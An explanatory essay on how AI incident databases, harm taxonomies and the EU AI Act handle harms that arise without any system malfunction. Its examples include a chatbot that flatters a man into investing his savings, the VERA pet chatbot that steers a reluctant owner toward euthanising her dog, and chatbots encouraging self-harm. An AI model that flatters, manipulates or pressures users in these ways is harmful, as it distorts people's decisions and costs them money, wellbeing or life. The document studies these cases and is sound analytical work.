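# Harms that fall between categories in AI incident taxonomies and regulation

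## What it means for an AI harm to have no broken system and no owner

Harm without malfunction occurs when an AI system works as built, or as its user asked, and the loss comes through what a misled person believes or decides. An engineer who inspected the software afterwards might find nothing to repair. For example, a fraudster clones a manager's voice, and an employee wires money to the wrong account. Or a chatbot goes along with a user's bad plan until the user carries it out.

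Institutions that deal with AI risk sort harms into categories, and many of those categories are based on an error, a break-in or a catastrophe. A harm that fits none of the categories may have no owner, meaning that nobody has to count it, report it, prevent it or pay for it.

### Why anyone sorts harms

How AI harms are classified matters for both research and legal obligations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built a framework for classifying AI harms so that analysts could understand how systems cause harm, notice new types earlier and send resources where prevention matters most. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition of an AI incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and that once it enters a law it also fixes the duties and liabilities of the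 companies involved. A narrow definition can leave a victim's harm out of a database, and in a statute it can also mean that no company has to report the harm or change anything.

Three kinds of scheme sort AI harms. Public incident databases collect reports, mostly from the press, of harms in which an AI system played a part. General AI laws, such as the EU AI Act, set requirements for AI systems and their makers. Sectoral rules, such as those on payments, elections or consumer protection, govern an activity whether or not it involves AI.

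The purpose of a category decides what ends up in it, and this effect has been measured in US securities law. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors before and after. Companies named the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The filings missed 44% of incidents that arose in a system's own capabilities and 58% of those that arose in its interaction with people.

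Companies disclose more than they used to. Their filings missed 68% of the incidents of 2022, but only 26% of those in the first six months of 2026. Disclosure of chatbot risks lags behind. Tesla warns investors about its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not mention the risk of people relying too heavily on their chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat these gaps as violations. The rule exists to protect investors, who have little reason to worry about a loss that falls on someone else and never reaches the company.

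### A blind car, a stolen model and an agreeable chatbot

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to CSET, the car's AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised the person too late. This is a malfunction, which means that a system fails to perform as intended or as its provider stated.

In an attack, by contrast, the problem is that somebody broke in, and the model may still run perfectly. One example is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. Sidhu and colleagues explain that SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, counts such a theft as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury.

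In a hypothetical case, a man asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to put his savings of 80,000 euros into his brother-in-law's restaurant. The chatbot praises his instinct for business, turns his hopeful guesses about turnover into a tidy forecast, and offers to draft the letter to his bank. He invests, and the restaurant closes within a year. No component failed, nobody hacked the system, and it produced the fluent, friendly, responsive text the company built it to produce.

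In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of recorded incidents, Hoffmann (2025) makes the general point that AI systems can do harm without malfunctioning or being misused. Hoffmann's term "integration harm" covers systems that work as intended in an unsuitable setting. Harm without malfunction is narrower than integration harm because it always occurs through someone's misled belief or decision, but it is also wider because it includes fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool that did exactly what the fraudster asked.

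An AI harm still requires some link to the system's behaviour. CSET gives the counterexample of a child who dials an expensive number at random on a phone that has an AI assistant. The assistant had no part in the call, so the bill is not an AI harm. The restaurant case is a better candidate, since the man might have kept his money if the forecast had looked worse.

The line between these harms and malfunctions is less clear than these examples suggest. Hoffmann counts errors of any kind as AI failures, and Allmendinger and colleagues likewise place false or misleading information among system failures. If the chatbot had made up a figure for the restaurant's local competition instead of flattering him, the same lost savings would have counted as a failure. Whether flattery is a fault depends on what the provider intended or promised. Outsiders often cannot see the intention, but if the provider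 publicly promised candour, flattery is a malfunction.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and mistaken reliance

Several things could have led the man to invest. In rational persuasion, the chatbot gives him reasons he can weigh, such as that the lease is cheap, the cook is good, and most of the risk is his. In deception, it gives him a false belief, such as that another investor has already signed. Manipulation changes what he believes or does by getting around or exploiting his judgment instead of informing it. For example, the chatbot may say only true things but keep returning to how hurt his sister will be if he refuses.

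People can mistakenly rely on an AI system without being pushed to, for example by treating a rough sketch as if an accountant had signed it. A common form of this is automation bias, which Hoffmann describes as the tendency to accept a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. In Hoffmann's example, the testing company ETS ran voice recognition on recordings of an English exam to catch people taking it for others. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and the human reviewers ETS employed to check it classified more than half of those tests as invalid. The software was plainly faulty, but the habit of deferring to it would have been the same had it worked.

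Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) belongs to the first group. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition fits a recommendation feed whose workings the user never sees. It fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because the target almost always notices them, yet people commonly call them manipulative.

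On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind. This may be a false belief, so deception is one kind of manipulation, but it may also be more guilt than the situation warrants, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The talk of the hurt sister would qualify if it made the man feel guiltier than he had reason to. The account leaves out pressure that fools nobody, so several philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but that definition doesn't explain what the two have in common.

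For chatbots, the most important disagreement about manipulation is whether the manipulator must know that the reasons offered are bad. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Other writers ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is objectively faulty, whatever the influencer thought of it. Mills's test would require showing that someone or something behind the restaurant forecast knew its reasons were bad. Attributing that knowledge to the software is contentious, and nobody at the company read the conversation. Much more of the objective test can be settled from the transcript.

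Manipulation matters to lawyers because, on a common view, it undermines the validity of consent. Medical ethicists often make its absence a condition of informed consent. Someone persuaded by good reasons has made his own decision and has to live with it, while someone who acted on a lie has a grievance against the liar. Manipulation through true statements doesn't fit clearly into either case. In 2025, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation as such and worked out how it would apply to AI and deepfakes.

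### The person in between

In every harm of this kind, a human choice comes between the system and the loss, so the cause is open to dispute. Courts commonly ask first whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide for the public in Hong Kong, they then ask whether the law should treat that conduct as the effective cause, a value judgment that often draws on common sense and policy. A defendant whose conduct meets the first test can still escape liability under the second if a new, independent event broke the chain of causation.

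The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of causation in law. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) explains their view that courts rely on the same distinctions people draw in everyday talk about causes. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people call the dropped match the cause. When a second person acts after the first and before the harm, the chain of causation breaks only if the second person's act was "free, voluntary and informed", as quoted in Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*.

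Those adjectives give the four kinds of influence different legal weight. A deceived person's act is not informed, so the deceiver stays responsible. An act that follows rational persuasion still fits the whole phrase. A man whom the chatbot pressured through guilt knew the facts but was arguably less than free, and a court could go either way. The person who lost the money through mistaken reliance seems to have the weakest case, since nobody else misinformed him. But he could reply that an intervening act has to be independent of what came before, and following advice is hardly independent of the advice.

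In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate the causal roles of a human and an AI system in short stories where the two emptied other people's bank accounts. When a user asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose hacking as the means, participants rated the AI's role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the AI asked for money and the human chose to hack, they rated the human above 90 and the AI below 30. Even when the AI specified the hacking and the human merely carried it out, they rated the human above 80 and the AI below 60.

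That is discouraging for anyone who acts on a chatbot's suggestion and later wants to hold its maker responsible. But the human in these stories knowingly committed a crime and had not been deceived, so the ratings may not carry over to someone who believed a falsehood. Another experiment added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, and their ratings of the human user fell. A claimant with evidence of what the company knew might therefore fare much better than one whose only evidence is a conversation.

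Legal doctrine has not settled the matter. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. Yao observes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is hard to apply when the user did not fully choose the harmful path and the developer did not specifically foresee it. The restaurant case also fits that description, although the chatbot only talked.

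### Four questions

Whether a harm has an owner comes down to four questions, which can be put to any case:

1. Is it recorded? A public database or an official register holds an entry for it.
2. Is it reportable? Some law obliges a company or another party to tell an authority.
3. Was it regulated beforehand? Somebody had a binding duty to prevent it.
4. Is it compensated? Somebody other than the victim bears the loss.

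A harm is unowned if most or all of the answers are no. The answers can differ for the same harm. For example, a database may include a death because a newspaper covered it, even though no company had to report it, and a bank may refund a fraud that no AI law addresses.

The man who lost money on the restaurant is embarrassed and tells only his wife, so the loss never reaches a journalist or an incident database. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report it, because nobody died or was injured and there was no threat of catastrophe. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, and the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable ones. A general-purpose chatbot is not ordinarily a high-risk system, but it may well run on a model with systemic risk. Even then,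 the provider would have to learn of the loss and accept that a failed investment is harm to property. In many countries, a human financial adviser would have needed a licence and would have had to ask the man how much he could afford to lose. The chatbot's provider will argue that these rules don't apply to it because it sells software, not financial advice.

His remaining option is to seek compensation. He would have to prove that he was harmed, that the company should have taken a precaution, and that its failure to do so caused the harm, as the Center for European Policy Analysis explains using its own hypothetical user. The EU's product liability rules, which a 2024 revision extended to software and AI, would not help him because they cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost in a bad investment. He would have to rely on his own country's general liability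 law and show that he emptied the account because of the chatbot's encouragement, not his own wish to help his family.

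## How public incident databases sort harms

Three public databases largely determine whether a harm without malfunction is recorded. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project, has collected incidents since November 2020. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. The third is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Anyone can submit a report to AIID or AIAAIC, and people review the entries there, but no company has to report to any of the three.

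A case involving a pet dog is a good test of the databases' categories. At an AI conference, Cal Lai, the chief executive of the pet-health startup AskVet, described a woman who had asked the company's chatbot, VERA, about her elderly dog's diarrhoea. VERA answered that the dog was at the end of his life and recommended euthanasia. The woman was distressed and did not want to do it, but VERA sent her a list of nearby clinics, and she eventually had the dog put down. Lai was pleased that she "forgot she was talking to a bot". The writer Laura Preston, who heard the talk, described "a series of escalating tactics" in the magazine *n+1*, and Futurism retold the story in 2024.

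VERA seems to have worked as built. According to a sponsored notice in Animal Health Digest (2023), AskVet combined ChatGPT with a database of more than 1.5 million conversations between vets and pet owners to give owners immediate, personalised answers about their animals' health. Nobody has established whether the dog needed to die, and the story reached the public third-hand, from a man promoting his product, so it is poor evidence of what chatbots do to people. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) still included the incident among 499 taken from AIID and AIAAIC.

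### Three definitions of an incident

Sidhu and colleagues quote the definitions that the three databases use. They differ in a few words that matter a great deal here.

| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | "harm or near harm event" | "event, circumstance or series of events" | "sudden known or unknown event" that "becomes public" |
| Role of the AI system | "implicated" | its "development, use or malfunction" leads to harm "directly or indirectly" | not specified |
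| Type of harm | to people, property or the environment | to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | any, in the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" |
| Must harm have occurred? | No, and an allegation is enough | Yes | No |

The OECD's phrase "development, use or malfunction" covers harm from using a system that had no fault, since any one of the three is enough. The word "indirectly" also allows for a human decision between the system and the loss. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), for example, attributes the man's death to the chatbot's "development and use".

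The OECD's definition is stricter about what counts as harm. Its list of harms doesn't include false beliefs, so deceiving someone counts as an incident only if a listed harm follows. VERA's case might qualify as harm to property, since the law in most countries treats a dog as property. But if the dog was dying in pain, the advice may have done no harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) has a separate category for potential dangers, the AI hazard, but it doesn't help here because the dog is already dead and the open question is whether his death was a harm.

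AIID's definition avoids this problem because it accepts alleged harms and near harms. It is also the loosest about the system's role, since an AI system can be "implicated" in an event without having caused it. According to the AI Incident Database, its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules because computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what counts as AI. The editors have also proposed treating a mere risk of harm as an "issue", and they introduced the term "variant" because some systems produce a large number of incidents. "Variant" suits chatbots, which may flatter thousands of people in much the same way.

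AIAAIC's definition covers harm that is only possible, but the word "sudden" excludes anything gradual. The dog's death was sudden, and it became public because Lai talked about it. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot for two years and slowly stops seeing friends has no date to report. AIAAIC's editors do not seem to apply the word strictly, since at least one of their records gives a range of several years. Still, Li and colleagues point out that both AIAAIC and AIID define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in either. Only the OECD's wording, "circumstance or series of events", clearly covers them, but its monitor depends on news outlets to report them.

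### What the taxonomies record

A definition determines which events get in. Taxonomies then sort them, and AIID hosts several.

The CSET framework classifies harms by their results. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm must have four elements: an entity that experienced the harm, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review their work. Many incidents in the database do not meet CSET's definition. Annotators placed 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, of which 59 met the definition, and 15 in health and social work, of which 7 did.

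A harm that passes through a person's decision can still meet the direct link, because one of the three levels of autonomy that CSET records, the one where VERA belongs, describes a system that suggests a decision to a human who actively chooses to follow it.

CSET then divides harm into tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no physical effect. The dog's death would be tangible and the woman's grief intangible. CSET notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse, which gives researchers a reason to concentrate on it. The framework's common categories include physical harm, financial loss, property damage, biased treatment and violations of privacy. None of these describes how VERA persuaded a reluctant owner. Users may add their own categories, so they could create one for manipulation.

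GMF (goals, methods and failures) classifies causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used, and which technical failure made it malfunction, and they mark each label as "known" or "potential". VERA's goal was to answer pet owners' questions, and its method was a large language model. The failure field stays blank unless the diagnosis was wrong.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1631* shows what that field is for. A veterinary hospital in Oregon reportedly used an AI tool to analyse a mass on a dog's neck. The tool allegedly classified a cancerous tumour as inflammation, and the dog needed a second operation and died. GMF suits cases like this, where an engineer can investigate the error and perhaps fix it. When a system causes harm without malfunctioning, the annotator either leaves GMF's most important field empty or is tempted to find a fault anyway.

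The third set of categories comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published descriptions of AI risks. Its causal taxonomy has fields for the entity that caused the harm, the intent and the timing. The timing is clear in VERA's case because AskVet had already released the chatbot. The entity could be the AI, which made the recommendation, or the human, who acted on it. The intent is also unclear. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. VERA recommended euthanasia and euthanasia followed, so the case could count as intentional even though nobody wished the woman any harm. But if the diagnosis was wrong, the harm was unintentional. Careful annotators who agree on every fact could therefore fill in the entity and intent fields differently.

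MIT's domain taxonomy comes closest to describing what happened. The fifth of its seven domains, human-computer interaction, includes a subdomain called "overreliance and unsafe use". This covers people who trust an AI system too much or treat it as human, as the woman did when she forgot that VERA was a bot. A second subdomain covers people who hand key decisions over to AI. But if the advice was wrong, the case could instead go under "false or misleading information" or "lack of capability or robustness", and neither label would show that she had relied on a machine.

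The domain taxonomy lists manipulation under malicious actors, as something criminals do with AI, and under system safety, as a dangerous capability or a tactic of a system pursuing its own goals. Neither category clearly covers a company's chatbot that pressures a customer towards a decision in the ordinary course of business.

### How many incidents each domain holds

By mid-2026, AIID had sorted 988 incidents under the MIT scheme, using classifications that the researcher Simon Mylius generated automatically. The database's incident numbers passed 1,600 that year, so the scheme covers perhaps three-fifths of the total.

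| MIT domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms, together | 40 | 4% |

AIID gives counts only for the five largest domains, so the last row is the total minus those five. Human-computer interaction therefore accounts for at most 40 incidents, and probably fewer. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone has 193.

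Harms that involve no malfunction appear on both sides of that comparison. Voice-cloning fraud clearly belongs under malicious actors, but an incident with neither a fault nor harmful intent is hard to classify. The low count for human-computer interaction may therefore reflect competing labels as much as how often people rely on AI too much.

### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET researchers first studied more than 200 AIID incidents for patterns in the "chain of harm", the events between a system's deployment and the damage. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from these patterns. The first incidents were not a random sample, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

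Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, the developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images. In misuse, a user does harm against the developer's wishes. In an attack, someone compromises the system. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. One incident can have several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the developer had designed the system for harm or a user had misused it, because outsiders seldom know which model was involved. Where it was unclear whether a developer had meant to do harm, Hoffmann assumed it had not, which moves some doubtful cases from harm by design to integration harm.

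Integration harm is the category most likely to cover users who are misled without anyone intending it. One of Hoffmann's examples is Amazon's search engine, which ranked books and other products that spread misinformation about vaccines above those that corrected it. The engine was working as intended by promoting popular and relevant products, but customers could come away with false beliefs. Other examples do not involve beliefs. Starbucks, for instance, used an algorithm to match staff to expected customers, which gave workers constantly changing shifts and unpredictable pay. Because the category includes both kinds of case, researchers cannot use it to measure how often people are harmed by believing a machine.

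The category for failures of human oversight does cover people's belief in a system's output. In the English-test case, ETS required two reviewers to agree before it declared a test invalid, but a second reviewer offers little protection if both defer to the same software. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the results. Hoffmann suspects both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Nobody seems to have examined the results as a whole, which would have made it obvious that the tool flagged almost everyone.

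People may also defer to a machine because deferring is safer for them. NarxCare scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker tells doctors to treat the score as information and not as a decision. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the scores. Some patients in severe pain have struggled to get medication as a result.

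Teaching people about AI is not a simple cure for overreliance. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew less about AI relied on it more, while people who knew more distrusted it excessively and made less accurate decisions. Designers often add explanations of an AI system's output to help users judge it, but these have sometimes made the biases worse.

Oversight failures involve someone whose job is to check the machine, such as a reviewer, a doctor or a driver, and VERA's customer had no such job. She asked the chatbot because she didn't know what was wrong with her dog, so she lacked the knowledge to catch its mistakes. Under Hoffmann's scheme, her case would probably be an AI failure if the advice was wrong, and integration harm if it was right but should have come from a vet.

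Hoffmann leaves out harms that do not occur as separate events, such as the damage that overreliance on AI does to education and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Hoffmann considers these worth analysing but hard to capture in an incident database. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of incidents, but it means that the 89 failures out of 200 describe the contents of AIID, not the harm that AI does in general.

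### Who gets hurt in the generative AI incidents

Li and colleagues examined only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They selected relevant incidents by hand from AIID and AIAAIC combined. They left out the OECD monitor because it collects incidents automatically and, in their view, defines them more broadly. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every technical or human failure that contributed.

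About 60% of the incidents (301 of 499) involved a failure in how someone used the system. Malicious use was the largest group, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. Failures in development, such as a model presenting false statements as facts, contributed to only 118. Counting only technical faults would therefore miss the main problem in most of these incidents.

Most of the victims had not used the system. They were people whose faces appeared in fake pornography, or companies that lost money to scammers using an AI imitation of an executive. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, covering 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found that most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems. When users of generative AI were harmed, the most common failure was a false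 statement by the model. VERA's case is unusual both because a user was harmed and because nobody has shown an error.

Of the 178 incidents in the largest category of harm, "autonomy", 108 were impersonation or identity theft, 69 concerned rights over creative work or a person's likeness, and only one was a loss of autonomy or agency. Readers might expect the category to include people whom a chatbot manipulated, but coercion or manipulation appears elsewhere in the data, with 4 incidents. Over-reliance and addiction also appear elsewhere, with one incident each.

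Those figures are too low even for the 499 incidents. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers recorded only the two most severe, so a case in which a chatbot manipulated someone into a fatal decision might appear only as a death. Any scheme that classifies harm by its outcome has this problem, because the record is less likely to show the persuasion behind a more severe result.

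When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers imagined the worst case and coded that. For VERA, they assumed that putting the dog down was the wrong choice and that its owner suffered significant harm. This kept the incident in the study, but it meant assuming a mistake that had not been proven. Without that assumption, the closest fit among the 14 failure modes might be "improper use", in which someone uses AI for work that needs a professional licence and fails to check the output properly. Under that label, the owner would be at fault, even though AskVet had built VERA to answer questions like hers.

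### What reporters notice

In the most recent large study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or plausibly could have been. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The OECD monitor, which Li and colleagues had excluded, has the definition best suited to slow harm.

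Misplaced trust is much easier to find in Jiao and colleagues' data. They had a category for over-reliance or designs that misleadingly make a system seem human, and they judged it the main failure in 146 incidents, or 11%. They also recorded 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. The comparison with Li and colleagues is rough, since the two studies cover different people and periods, and one classifies over-reliance as a type of failure and the other as a type of harm. But part of the difference probably comes from having a suitable category. The two annotators agreed only moderately on failure types, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

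Even in this larger collection, the most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that it outweighs emotional dependency or subtle persuasion. Public reporting favours events that are acute, give grounds for legal action and make a clear news story, such as fake nude images circulating in a school. A child's growing attachment to a chatbot may have none of these features until serious harm occurs. Jiao and colleagues describe how a conversation can create dependency over weeks even though no single message breaks any rule, so there may never be one event to report.

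The companies that run chatbots may not notice such harms either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies cannot see some harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them. But people who still believe a chatbot that misled them do not know they have anything to report.

These biases make trends hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues explain that a rising count of incidents may mean that journalists are paying more attention, that more people are using AI, or that AI is doing more harm per use. They propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing their growth rates.

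Their worked example shows that the number of entries can be a poor measure of how often a harm occurs. They searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they estimated the number of conversations behind each entry, the total stayed at 2 for 2024 but rose to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people and three reported safety tests. The other three each combined many cases, and one of those drew on figures OpenAI had released about users. A single disclosure by a company can therefore change the apparent size of a problem far more than a year of news reports about individual victims.

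### Whether one taxonomy would be better

Sidhu and colleagues report that AIID's editors deliberately chose not to adopt an official taxonomy, because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently and because overlapping taxonomies are useful for different purposes. For example, GMF helps engineers look for causes, while CSET's framework helps policy analysts compare kinds of damage. Sidhu and colleagues accept this argument for taxonomies but not for definitions. A database can use several taxonomies at once, but a company subject to two legal definitions of an incident can face conflicting duties.

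VERA's case mostly supports the editors. GMF does not cover the woman's misplaced trust, but MIT's domain taxonomy does, and CSET's framework records that she made the final decision. Together they describe the case better than any one of them alone. The advantage is smaller in practice because nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database, so researchers can combine them only for incidents where their coverage overlaps.

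A better taxonomy would also not help with harms that never reach the database. The OECD's common framework for reporting incidents already lists over-reliance as a possible cause. The man who lost his savings on the restaurant could therefore describe his loss on an existing form, though filling it in is voluntary.

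## How the EU AI Act sorts harms

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some AI practices, obliges companies to report certain harms, and lets regulators fine those that don't comply. The incident databases have no such powers. They also sort events by what happened, whereas the Act mostly sorts AI systems by the use their makers intend. So whether anyone has to prevent or report a harm depends largely on which category the system was in before anything went wrong.

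The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices. High-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications, are legal if they meet strict requirements. Chatbots and image generators must be identified as AI, and most other systems face few or no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which power chatbots and many other products.

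### What the manipulation bans require

Two of the bans in Article 5 matter most for harm without malfunction. One bans manipulation and deception, and the other bans exploiting vulnerable people. Both took effect in February 2025. Neither requires the AI system to have malfunctioned, but a regulator would have to prove everything in one of the columns below. The columns follow the wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

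| | Manipulation: Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation: Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" |
| Behaviour | The system materially distorts it, or has that objective | The same |
| Judgment | The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Nothing to prove |
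| Decision | The person would not otherwise have made it | Nothing to prove |
| Harm | Significant harm to someone, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

For the man who lost 80,000 euros on his brother-in-law's restaurant, the hardest element to establish would be the technique. The chatbot praised him and tidied up his guesses, but it is unclear whether it did so "purposefully". This raises again the philosophers' dispute about whether a manipulator must know that the reasons on offer are bad. Article 5 combines elements of both positions, since the technique must be purposeful but the distortion of behaviour can be merely an effect.

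The European Commission reads the ban broadly. Its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include the example of a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to help people live healthily but instead exploits users' weaknesses and steers them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. If some users will foreseeably follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider didn't intend the harm. The Commission also accepts that a model can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone wanting it to. On that reading, the ban might also cover flattery that a model learned because users rated flattering answers highly.

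The chatbot's provider could reasonably reply that the Act's preamble accepts common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, and that the guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A friendly manner is common in commercial products. The man's better argument is that the forecast made his own hopeful guesses look like analysis. The guidelines can't settle the point because they are not binding, and the European Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

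A regulator would then have to show that the chatbot impaired the man's judgment and changed his decision, which is difficult because he wanted to help his family before he opened the chatbot. Evidence about many users might work better, since Article 5 covers groups as well as individuals, and harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened. If a company's own tests showed that people were twice as likely to back a bad investment after talking to the flattering version of a chatbot, the regulator would not need to reconstruct what one man was thinking.

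The harm itself would be easier to prove. The guidelines count financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and the preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. In this respect the ban is better suited to slow damage than the incident databases, which record single events.

The ban on exploitation has fewer elements. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards children for taking on increasingly risky challenges and a system that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods. But the ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. A middle-aged man with savings who is exploited through his affection for his brother-in-law isn't covered. Nor is someone who is lonely, newly bereaved or in love, unless one of the listed vulnerabilities also applies. A serious mental illness may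 count as a disability, though a company might not know that a user has one.

The manipulation ban also applies to people who use AI systems. In another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone. This clearly breaches the ban, but the ban adds little because fraud was already a crime. It is harder to say whether the firm that sold the voice-cloning software also breached it, because the fraudster chose whom to deceive and how.

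A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The money does not go to the victims, who have to seek compensation under other laws.

### What counts as high-risk

The Act imposes little on the makers of most harmful but lawful systems unless those systems are classed as high-risk. Annex III lists particular high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. In most of these uses, an institution uses AI to judge a person, for example to decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or asylum.

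If the restaurant investor's bank had used AI to score his creditworthiness, that system would have been high-risk under Annex III. Annex III does not list the kind of chatbot that encouraged him to empty his account and offered to write to the bank for him. It protects people much more from AI systems that assess them than from those that influence their opinions.

The entry on elections is the main exception. It covers systems whose makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. Because the entry depends on intended use, it does not obviously cover a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about the candidates, even if its answers change how they vote.

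Annex III has no entry for companion chatbots, general-purpose chatbots, or AI that advises consumers about money, relationships or pets. A companion chatbot could still qualify as high-risk under the entry on emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A companion that infers loneliness from a user's voice may therefore be high-risk, but one that infers it from typed messages is not.

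According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, draft Commission guidelines say that a provider can't avoid the list of high-risk uses just by forbidding those uses in its terms of service if the product's documentation or marketing makes them feasible and foreseeable. The provider has to exclude them clearly and consistently in all its materials. This requirement doesn't add any uses to the list.

Listing a system as high-risk brings duties to look for foreseeable risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The legislators addressed this problem for employees who supervise high-risk systems, but not for customers who ask a chatbot what to do.

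None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

A companion or general-purpose chatbot is more likely to come under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains four duties:

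- Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect.
- Businesses that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same goes for text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

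Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

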